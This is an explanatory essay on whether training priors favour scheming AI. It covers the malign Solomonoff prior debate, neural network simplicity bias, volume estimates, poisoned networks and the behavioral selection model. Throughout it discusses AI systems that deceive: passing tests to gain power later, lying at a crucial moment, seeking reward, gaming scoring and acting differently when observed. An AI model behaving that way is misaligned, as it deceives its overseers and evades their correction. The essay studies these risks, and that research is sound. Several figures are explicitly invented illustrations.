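An informal argument suggests that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not contain a daemon. A daemon that solves the problem only as a means to something else first has to conclude that it should solve it. If we remove the gates used to reach this conclusion and keep those that produce the solution, we get a smaller circuit with the same answers, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

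Hubinger argued in 2019 that this reasoning can fail. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) summarises his key idea, that a fast program can run other programs that are slower than they need to be. Suppose the fastest way to classify some pictures is to search for a suitable neural network and then run it. A search that stops at the first network that works takes 1,000 steps, and that network takes 50 steps to run, five of which it spends on scheming. A search for a network without the wasted steps takes 1,200 steps, and that network takes 45 steps to run. The totals are 1,050 steps for the first method and 1,245 for the second, so the faster method produces the schemer.

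With these invented numbers, the idea stops working once the same network classifies more than 40 pictures, because the five steps wasted on each picture then add up to more than the 200 steps saved in the search. It also stops working if the pictures always come from the same source, because the program can store a good network from the start instead of searching for one. The wasted steps remain only when a program has to learn something new each time and then uses it briefly.

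Hubinger's idea shows that minimising the total computation doesn't minimise the computation in every part. It doesn't show that daemons are common in small circuits. He once thought that a prior over circuits might exclude deceptive systems, but he no longer thought so by the time of his 2024 exchange with Belrose.

### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

The argument about scheming concerns trained agents, where the program that training selects is itself the schemer. In 2016, Christiano made a separate argument about predictors that use the universal prior. Such a predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs that fit the data so far. Neither the predictor nor the programs need goals, but some of the programs simulate worlds containing the agents that Christiano worries about.

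*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes one possible use of such a predictor. A person spends a year in a sealed room thinking about a question. The predictor forecasts what the person will say at the end, so everyone else gets the answer a year early. If the answer affects an important decision, anyone who controls the forecast can influence that decision.

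As Xu develops it, the argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, because simple physical laws and a simple starting state take few bits to describe. The universal prior does not penalise them for running for a very long time.
2. In some of these universes, life evolves and produces agents with preferences, who gradually gain control of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their physics is simple. They realise that a program simulating their universe has a large weight in the universal prior, and that their own actions affect its output.
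4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would most likely read its output from. They also look for places in other universes where someone relies on the universal prior, and use those parts of their own universe to send out correct predictions of the data there. The program that simulates them therefore survives as data comes in.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they send a false one that serves their own ends.

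Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted the game into six bytes in one language, which hold about four bytes of information. To those four bytes, Xu adds eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for how to read the output, then rounds the total up to 16. The eight bytes are a guess, since nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to life. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents, while the data the predictor would have seen contains at least a megabyte of information.

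A program that predicts correctly for a while and then lies need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because its code doesn't have to contain the lie. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe. The agents in that universe come up with the plan themselves, much as Hubinger's deceptive system works out how to behave from its model of the world.

The agents also gain because the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Xu suggests that they would concentrate on predictors whose machine gives the agents' universe a short description. Such predictors might exist in only one universe in a million or a billion. If only one decision in a thousand matters to the agents, they can ignore the others too. Together, these restrictions make their predictions between a billion and a trillion times more likely to match the data they care about, a gain of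 about 30 to 40 bits. The fractions of universes and decisions are rough guesses, and the result depends entirely on them.

### The cost of locating the data

An advantage of 40 bits would not matter if an honest program were thousands of bits shorter than the agents' program, but honest programs are not short either. To predict a camera's output by simulating our universe, a program needs the laws of physics, the starting state and information to locate that camera. The agents' program needs the laws and starting state of their universe, a way to read its output, and information specifying which of many possible targets the agents are imitating.

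Suppose a universe contains 2^300 places from which data could come, and 2^250 of them are predictors that someone relies on for important decisions. The honest program needs 300 bits to pick out one of the places. The agents choose only among the important ones, so their program needs 250. Their program gets more weight under the prior if the rest of it takes fewer than 50 bits more than the rest of the honest program.

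*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) reduces the dispute to the same comparison. Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument because he thought that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. If that reasoning leads to the conclusion that the predictor may be in a simulation, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and the predictor hasn't been tricked. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer. It allows for its data coming from the middle of a star or from a cloud of dust. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the honest program needs extra bits to specify this. Agents who care only about influencing decision-makers get most of that information without needing extra bits for it.

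Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he still guesses the universal prior is not malign in practice. The argument requires the agents' universe to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Different groups of agents might want different predictions, and would then have to coordinate. Xu suggests that if 100 groups have equal influence, each could interfere 1% of the time, but this assumes they can all arrive at the same arrangement without communicating.

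Each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against programs that would have interfered, so Wyeth expects the predictor to learn eventually that it is not in that kind of simulation. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argues that the agents can avoid this by running new simulations that match everything the predictor has seen so far. Dai imagines a universe that runs a trillion simulations of the predictor's planet, each with about the same weight as the real planet, so together they dominate. But picking out one of a trillion equally accessible simulations takes about 40 bits, so the simulations dominate only if a program can pick out each one about as briefly as the honest program picks out the real planet.

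A critic of Christiano's original post argued that the agents can't tell which signal will produce which message. On a Turing machine with a separate output tape, the instructions for writing to that tape leave no trace in the simulated world, and for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another of the same length writes a 0.

This objection probably puts the agents at a disadvantage of only a few bits. They can choose one code and use it consistently. The predictor then keeps the machines that read their world with that code, because they predict correctly, and discards the others. If there are 1,000 equally short ways to read the output, the agents lose about ten bits by guessing one of them, and they would lose fewer by sending messages in several codes at once. But they might have to reshape large parts of their world to send a message, and they may have better uses for those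 parts.

### Computable agents and an uncomputable prior

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a computable approximation, so they can affect the universal prior but can't work out what effect they want to have.

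Agents who simulate the users of an approximation face a further problem. If the approximation gives weight to the agents' own universe, they have to simulate a world with a predictor that simulates them, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because it also has to compute irrelevant things such as distant galaxies. The agents therefore see the predictor read their output only long after they produced it. Nostalgebraist grants that the agents might avoid this by reasoning about the future without fully simulating it, but they would have to forecast events in another world over an immense period.

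People who need answers in a reasonable time would also choose an approximation that favours fast programs. This approximation would give little weight to the agents, who live in a short but extremely slow program. Nostalgebraist concludes that the agents don't understand the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they can't influence something like the speed prior, which they can understand.

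One participant replied by comparing the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit this without building a copy of the government. Another participant countered that the other nine experts can do the same, so predicting the outcome requires reasoning about all of them. The first participant answered that people play games of this kind well all the time. A chess program can choose good moves even if it treats its opponent's moves as random after a few turns.

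Nostalgebraist replied that some approximations leave out what matters. The air next to an aeroplane's wing forms a very thin layer that behaves differently from the rest. A calculation that ignores this layer includes almost all of the air but gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The step from a computable predictor to an uncomputable one might be similar, and nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle it. One respondent agreed with most of the criticism but thought it showed that the hypothetical was confused, not that the argument was wrong. The answer depends on how someone gets access to an uncomputable prior, or what approximation they use instead.

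### A speed penalty for predictors

For trained agents, a logarithmic penalty was too small to matter, because a schemer might use only slightly more computation. Simulating a universe, however, takes so many steps that even the logarithm is large. The following invented numbers show how the three priors can disagree. The last program predicts the camera with rules of thumb instead of simulating a universe.

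| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Levin's cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe with manipulative agents | 1,250 | 10^150 | 1,748 |
| Honest simulation of our universe | 1,300 | 10^120 | 1,699 |
| Rules of thumb | 10,000 | 10^9 | 10,030 |

The universal prior favours the agents over the honest simulation by a factor of 2^50. Levin complexity favours the honest simulation by about the same factor, because the agents' program has to produce life and simulate other universes before it can predict anything. Schmidhuber's speed prior makes the two programs almost equally likely because it counts length twice.

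The rules of thumb have far less weight than either simulation under all three priors. A logarithmic penalty adds only a few hundred bits for simulating an entire universe, far fewer than a long list of rules requires. So neither speed-sensitive prior removes simulated universes from the predictor's hypotheses, and whether the agents dominate still depends on small differences between large numbers.

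This also means that a logarithmic penalty does little harm to prediction. Suppose we count one bit of error whenever a predictor gives a 50% probability to what then happens, two bits for 25%, and so on. The total error of a predictor that averages over programs exceeds any single program's error by at most that program's cost. In the table, the honest simulation predicts perfectly, so the limit on the averaging predictor's total error rises from 1,300 bits under the universal prior to about 1,700 under Levin's cost.

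A strict time limit would have a much larger effect. If no program may run for more than 10^30 steps, both simulations (the manipulative universe and the true theory) are excluded, only the rules of thumb remain, and the bound on the error rises to about 10,000 bits. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant said he normally thinks about this kind of predictor, which gives equal weight to all programs up to some length and caps their running time. When someone objected that the cap would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, he replied that scientists rarely simulate anything from fundamental physics either, and that he only wanted a computable predictor that works well.

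The critic still objected that the program that works best under the cap could itself be a reasoner with goals. It could predict correctly for years and then lie once at a crucial moment without exceeding the limit on total error. Hubinger raises the same worry about fast programs. Xu also thinks a speed prior might reduce the influence of simulated agents, but allows that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate.

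In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem can affect any AI that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about other universes. She expects this to include AIs that use speed priors or neural networks, and thinks the problem has little to do with the universal prior's disregard for running time. She proposes changing what the hypotheses are about, because a theory of the AI's own observations has to explain why the AI is in that particular place, and the simulation story explains this simply.

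*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) also says that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general one can replace it. Any kind of predictor might believe that, for each real copy of itself, there are a million simulated copies with exactly the same observations. Its forecast of what it will see next is then almost entirely a forecast of what the simulators will show it, so they can change the forecast by changing what they show.

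The predictor still needs a reason to believe in all those copies, and a penalty for running time can weaken it. If a universe takes a million times as long to run because it contains a million simulations, its weight under Levin's penalty falls by a factor of a million, which cancels the advantage of the extra copies. If the simulations take up only a small part of the universe's computation, the penalty is much smaller and most of the advantage remains.

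## The prior of a trained neural network

Developers train neural networks rather than drawing programs from a tape, with or without a penalty for running time. They fix a network's structure, set its weights at random, and then adjust the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. In her exchange with Hubinger, Belrose said that a correct calculation would start from the distribution of those initial weights. That distribution is simple, with each weight usually drawn independently from a bell curve or a fixed range. But many different settings of the weights can compute the same function, so a prior that spreads probability evenly over weights can still make some functions much more likely than others.

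The prior over functions is

P(f) = probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f

Suppose training picked at random among all the weights that fit the data. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits would then be P(f) divided by the sum of P over all functions that fit. This is the same conditioning as in the argument from random programs, with weights in place of programs. How well this model describes real networks depends on what P(f) looks like and on how closely gradient descent resembles a random pick.

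### Random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network small enough for them to count its functions. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

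Some functions appeared many times in the sample, whereas a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1.1%. If the same rule holds for the whole list, probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, and about 10^19 functions, fewer than one in 10^19 of all functions, account for half of the total probability. These last figures are extrapolations, because a sample of ten billion can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

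The common functions are simple, in the sense that a standard compression method can shorten the list of their 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference to the result. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs also favoured simple labellings.

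The bound implies that a complex function can't be common, but it allows a simple function to be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, only that any strong bias must favour simplicity.

A network might favour simple functions but generalise well for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks with a different kind of unit, for which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly. They also tested a learner that chose uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training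 data. It did no better than chance, as the parody about overfitting implies for a prior that treats functions equally.

Even the networks with the weaker bias gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This bias was still too weak, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^-K, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total. With a weaker bias, complex functions get most of the probability because there are so many more of them. The networks that generalised well were close to this balance. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes their bias as exactly counteracting the growth in the number of functions.

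The universal prior declines at the same rate, so a random network resembles a random program more than one might expect. However, the measurements of this resemblance cover functions with 128 inputs and use compressibility as a proxy for program length.

### Does gradient descent pick at random?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared real training with a random pick. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection, until it made no errors on them. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, and treated each list of 100 labels as a function. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible lists, and only about one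 in 10^25 has three errors or fewer.

They trained the network with SGD a million times from different starting weights, and took a million samples from a mathematical approximation of the random pick. The average error on new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random samples. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and for most of these, the probabilities under the two methods were within a factor of ten of each other.

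An idealised model of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, did worse. It missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

The approximation of the random pick is the weak point, because it is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Nobody had drawn a million random networks that fit 10,000 images, because that would take far too long. If random networks assigned labels like coin flips, about one in 65,000 would fit 16 two-class examples, about one in four billion would fit 32, and practically none would fit 10,000.

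With few enough training examples, one can find a network that fits them by guessing its weights. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights until a network got every training example right, a method usually called guess-and-check. The slides for the paper include a test with 16 digits from two classes. The guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD. This result led to the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise mainly because weights that generalise well fill much more of weight space than weights that fit the training data but fail on new data.

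Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) also guessed networks, using up to 32 training examples, and found them less accurate than trained ones. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang's group had set the initial weights and scaled the loss. Yang and co-authors (2026) used much more training data and a method from molecular physics to estimate how much of the weight space had each level of accuracy. In many of their models, the most common accuracy among networks that fit the data was at least as high as the accuracy SGD achieved.

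Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, though it is 2^75,958 for their basic model. Their program moves between these networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It counts its visits to each combination of training and test accuracy, and reduces the probability of returning to combinations it has visited often. Once it visits all of them equally, the size of the reduction for each combination gives an estimate of how many networks have it. The longest run took 645 hours.

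These are the results for the basic model on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes, with ten classes each. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among networks that got every training example right.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
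| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more data, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothes. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's biases matter most when data are scarce, and that the shape of the weight space matters more as data accumulate.

The digits support this less clearly than the gap in accuracy suggests, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the gap has to shrink as both methods improve. The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on clothes the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. So even with 600 examples, gradient descent chose networks that differ noticeably from typical networks that fit the examples.

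### Why a random network can generalise

The theory has moved in the same direction as these experiments, with some complications. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks evenly among all the weights, within some range, that fit the training data. They call it the dumbest possible optimiser. They prove that it generalises if a much smaller network could also explain the data. If the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples, the error rate on new inputs is at most roughly

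w × d × W × D ÷ n

leaving out constants and logarithms.

Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, with about nine million weights, and a network with three layers of ten units could do the job. The small network can sit inside the large one if the other units don't disturb it. This restricts only the connections leading into the small network's ten units in each layer, about 90,000 weights. The remaining 8.9 million can take almost any value. As with the spare bits, these spare weights mean that one small solution accounts for an enormous volume of large ones. In the formula, the amount of data required grows with 300,000, not nine million.

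Earlier proofs of this kind needed weights with a limited set of values, because a continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang handle continuous weights by showing that the small network still works when every weight is slightly off. They also allow for wrong labels in the training data. A small network with an add-on that memorises the wrong labels is still fairly small, so the randomly picked network mostly follows the true rule, with a few exceptions.

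This counting argument works because it counts weight settings and gives a reason why most of them behave alike. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, which in this example is useless until n is well above 300,000. It also doesn't show how gradient descent compares. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for simple cases that guess-and-check gets worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Nobody has yet reconciled this with the 2026 experiments, in which wider networks did slightly better under random sampling and depth had mixed effects.

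### The odds of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions hardly change. To find the size of this region, they moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and measured how far they could go in each before leaving it. Their estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits.

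The number is hard to interpret as a description length. A file with 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes about 990 million bits, so the model has a description at least 200 million bits shorter than the estimate. The estimate may be this high because the method tends to underestimate volumes, as Scherlis and Belrose warn. Another possible reason is that training moves some weights far outside their starting range, where the initial distribution gives them very little probability.

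Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" a second by also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also found much smaller volumes for poisoned networks, and they suggest that this explains why ordinary training never produces them.

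A poisoned network is the closest thing to a schemer in these experiments, since it performs well in training and badly elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates could eventually help detect scheming. But the poisoned network has to get many unrelated images wrong, which takes a lot of information to specify. A schemer's bad behaviour would all follow from one goal, which might take only a few bits to describe. So the smaller volume of poisoned networks is good evidence against random misbehaviour but poor evidence against scheming.

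Scherlis and Belrose find it plausible that training ends up in a given region of good weights with a probability roughly proportional to the region's size, but they don't think that it picks at random among individual weight settings. Their results fit the idea about regions, but they say more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version of it.

### Volume and program length

If volume decides what training finds, the arguments about simple goals need a connection between volume and program length. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, supplies part of it. Take a solution that training might find, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is at most c higher. As c gets small,

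V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time we halve the permitted extra loss, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to meet the tighter limit. λ is half the number of weights if every weight has to be right, and lower if some weights can vary freely.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Let its output be a × tanh(b × input), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero. The output is close to zero everywhere if either weight is close to zero, but matching some other particular curve requires both weights to be right. If the loss is the squared error and we allow an extra loss of one millionth, each weight that matters must be correct to within about a thousandth. The zero function then takes up a few thousandths of the space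 of weights, and the other curve takes up a few millionths. The coefficient is 1/2 for the zero function and 1 for the other curve.

A commenter on beren's *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes this scaling of volume as the core of the theory, which also relates the scaling to how well a model generalises. With n training examples, the smallest detectable increase in loss is about 1/n, so a solution that fits perfectly has a weight of roughly n^-λ. If two solutions fit a million examples equally well and their values of λ differ by 1, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the solution with the lower λ.

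A large volume implies a short description. If a behaviour on some finite set of inputs takes up 2^-b of the weight space, a code like the one in the coding theorem can specify it in about b bits, plus a description of the network's structure. But a short description doesn't always imply a large volume. A short program can generate millions of weights by scrambling the digits of a number. The resulting network has a short description, but hardly any of its weights may be free to vary without changing its behaviour. A program that repeats a step a million times can also be very short, but a network with ten layers may be unable to run it.

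The case for scheming depends on the reverse claim, that short goals have large volumes in an actual network. Otherwise, the schemer's shorter goal doesn't make schemers likely. The theory doesn't yet establish the reverse claim. It is also limited because its formula describes the limit as c goes to zero, while training stops at a definite loss, and because it describes Bayesian updating, which gradient descent resembles only in some respects.

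Even the coefficient depends on how it is measured. Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's volume shrank as if none of its weights were redundant, whereas studies of the local learning coefficient find that many are. They suspect the difference comes from comparing predictions instead of losses, or from using a bell curve for the initial weights.

### Digits and motives

In the experiment with a million training runs, two networks counted as the same if they agreed on 100 test images. By that standard, a schemer and a well-behaved system that give the same answers on the test are also the same. The theorem on random networks has a similar limitation. It bounds the error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover what a system would do when it first finds itself unsupervised. Researchers could add such situations to the test inputs, but they would then have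 to measure how often random networks that pass the rest of the test take one action or the other, and the networks in these experiments can't plan at all.

The precision required is also far beyond current methods. Carlsmith's doubts about the schemer's simpler goal concerned savings of a few bits, 15 in the example with a million concepts. In an estimate of 1.2 billion bits, 15 bits is about one part in 80 million. Comparing similar networks might cancel most of the error, but nobody has shown that it cancels enough to detect a 15-bit difference.

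These results still make it hard to argue that training picks evenly among functions, or that simplicity is a philosopher's invention with no counterpart in real networks. They don't show which motives are simple for a network, and the answer changes during training.

### Pretraining, rewards and the order of training

A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high reward. Pretraining starts from random weights, and each later stage starts from the network that the previous one produced.

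For reinforcement learning, this can be made exact in one common case. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers become less likely under the pretrained model. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the pretrained model) × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The pretrained model plays the part of the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence. Suppose that the pretrained model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 times, and that its reward is higher than that of all other answers by 10β. Its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. An answer that the pretrained model would give once in a trillion times stays rare, at about one in 45 million. The formula concerns answers and not motives, but it shows how pretraining can outweigh a reward that would have decided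 the matter on its own.

Pretraining also changes which goals are easy to specify, because it gives the network concepts that a goal can refer to. This is like switching to a programming language with a built-in library of human concepts. Helpful goals might then be easy to specify, but so might the goals of the power-hungry machines in science fiction.

The order of the training stages can matter too. Conditioning a prior on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order, but gradient descent may not. Suppose training moves a single weight towards the nearer of two equally good values, 0 and 10. If the weight starts at 4, it ends at 0, but if an earlier stage had moved it to 7, it would end at 10. Researchers call a training process path-dependent if such details of its history affect the result.

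Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment also considers this possibility. If a system comes to understand its training while its goals are still crude approximations of what the developers want, it could start to behave well to protect those goals, and training would no longer tend to correct them. If its goals are already right by then, the same final data could produce a well-behaved system, and no measure of program length distinguishes these two histories.

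When training is path-dependent, the relevant quantity is the share of the initial distribution that leads to each outcome under the whole sequence of training, rather than the volume of good weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring this share directly, since it corresponds almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour. For a large language model, that would mean accounting for every stage of training.

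### Motives that cause their own selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) instead start with what training rewards. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does. A motive is one kind of pattern. Training gives more influence to patterns whose behaviour earns reward and less to the others. Redwood Research, which published the post, says we should therefore expect an AI to have patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected.

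Several different motives pass this test. An AI could want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, and Mallen and Shlegeris call such an AI a fitness-seeker. It could also be a schemer, or have a patchwork of imperfect drives that together produce high-reward behaviour. When several motives do equally well, the prior determines which one training produces. The prior includes everything that makes one pattern easier for training to find than another, such as simplicity, speed and resemblance to patterns learned in pretraining.

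A small model shows how the two factors interact. Suppose that before reinforcement learning there is a 90% probability that the dominant motive is to do the task as intended, a 9% probability that it is to get reward and a 1% probability that it is to scheme. Each round of training multiplies each probability by the average reward the motive earns, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the last column, 1% of the tasks reward cheating, and the intended motive earns nothing on those.

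| Motive | Before | After 1,000 rounds, accurate reward | After 1,000 rounds, flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as intended | 90% | 90% | 0.04% |
| Get reward | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| Scheme | 1% | 1% | 10% |

When the rewards are accurate, selection leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. A small flaw in the rewards nearly eliminates the intended motive, even though the prior strongly favoured it. The reward-seeker stays nine times as likely as the schemer throughout, because both earn the same reward. Barnett's worry that developers might accidentally reward scheming corresponds to the last column and doesn't depend on counting goals.

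Selection is less clean in practice than in the example with invented numbers. A real network contains many patterns at once, and gradient descent can alter or combine them as well as change their shares. An AI that cheats in one kind of task could learn a narrow habit of cheating in such tasks and keep its other motives. Whether it develops this habit or a general wish for reward again depends on the prior.

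In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one commenter argues that the difference between fitness-seekers and schemers matters a great deal in practice. A fitness-seeker will more likely than not behave after training much as it did before, and it probably wants something limited, while a schemer is close to the worst case. The commenter also expects more thinking about the prior to be fruitful and asks for more experiments.

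The behavioral selection model also leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges this omission and describes the model as useful mainly in the short to medium term because of it. An AI with a mix of drives might think them over and settle on motives that training never selected. If so, a correct distribution over motives at the end of training could still give wrong predictions about what the AI does a year later.

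### Characters learned from text

Another approach treats pretraining as the main source of motives. To predict human text, a model has to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, from careful doctors to swindlers. According to persona-based accounts, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. The prior is then a distribution over characters, and the examples in later training are evidence about which one is speaking.

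This changes how narrow training should generalise. Suppose developers reward a model for cheating on programming tests. If motives are separate habits, the model learns only to cheat on those tests. If motives belong to characters, cheating is also evidence of a dishonest character, and the model may become less honest about other things. For example, suppose an honest character starts with a probability of 99% and cheats on one test in 100, while a dishonest one starts with 1% and cheats on half of them. The dishonest character's probability rises to about 34% after one example of cheating and about 96% after two. The same reasoning helps developers when they train on good behaviour, because examples of honesty in one area are evidence of a character who is honest elsewhere.

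Persona accounts fit an AI best while it stays close to its pretraining. Long reinforcement learning on tasks that no human character ever faced could produce motives that don't correspond to any such character. *From personas to intentions* raises this possibility and argues that natural language may be unable to describe some of the structures behind a model's behaviour. It also objects that most existing methods describe how a model behaves in ordinary situations or explore its behaviour without a clear plan, while researchers need evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations of its motives.

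Evidence from trained models does not yet distinguish these explanations well. Language models mostly do what people ask, which is evidence against the idea that nearly all goals consistent with good training are strange and dangerous. They also sometimes exploit mistakes in how a task is scored, and behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. A fitness-seeker would do both, but so would a model with a few bad habits, or one playing a character who cuts corners. A capable schemer might do neither while it was being observed. *From personas to intentions* points out that safety training can improve a model's results on behavioural tests without changing its underlying motives. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to either find situations where the explanations predict different actions and the model has no reason to hide its choice, or learn to recognise motives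 inside the network.

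## A worked example: the same programs under six priors

Nobody can yet calculate what share of the networks that pass a test would be schemers. For a few invented programs the calculation takes only a few lines, and it shows how much of the answer comes from the prior. All the lengths, running times and counts in this example are made up. Three families of programs pass the same test:

| Family | Length of each program (bits) | Number of programs | Running time (steps) |
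|---|---|---|---|
| A: task rules | 95 | 1 | 2^5 = 32 |
| B: planner with the intended goal | 70 + 20 = 90 | 1 | 2^20, about 1 million |
| C: planner with another goal | 70 + 8 + 20 = 98 | 2^19 = 524,288 | 2^25, about 34 million |

A follows rules that cover only the tasks on the test. B has a 70-bit planner and a 20-bit description of what its developers want. The programs in C use the same planner to pursue something else, and they pass the test because passing will let them gain power later. The eight extra bits encode what they need to reason about this.

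With 20 bits there are 2^20 possible goals, about a million. Half of them, 2^19, give the planner a strategic reason to pass the test. The rest, apart from the intended goal, produce programs that fail it. The machine is prefix-free and ignores any bits after a complete program. No program outside the three families passes, so a family's share is its weight divided by the total weight of all three.

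| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal weights, 200-bit strings | 2^105 | 2^110 | 2^121 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 2. Universal prior | 2^-95 | 2^-90 | 2^-79 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 3. Equal weights, 92-bit strings | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4. Length weights divided by running time | 2^-100 | 2^-110 | 2^-104 | 94.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
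| 5. Universal prior, intended goal in 5 bits | 2^-95 | 2^-75 | 2^-79 | under 0.001% | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 6. Equal weight per family | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Each family wins under at least one prior, although the programs and the test results are the same throughout.

### Half a million long programs

Under the universal prior, A weighs 2^-95 and B weighs 2^-90. Each program in C weighs 2^-98, and there are 2^19 of them, so together they weigh 2^(19−98) = 2^-79. Dividing all three weights by 2^-95 gives 1, 32 and 65,536, which add up to 65,569. C's share is 65,536 ÷ 65,569, or 99.95%.

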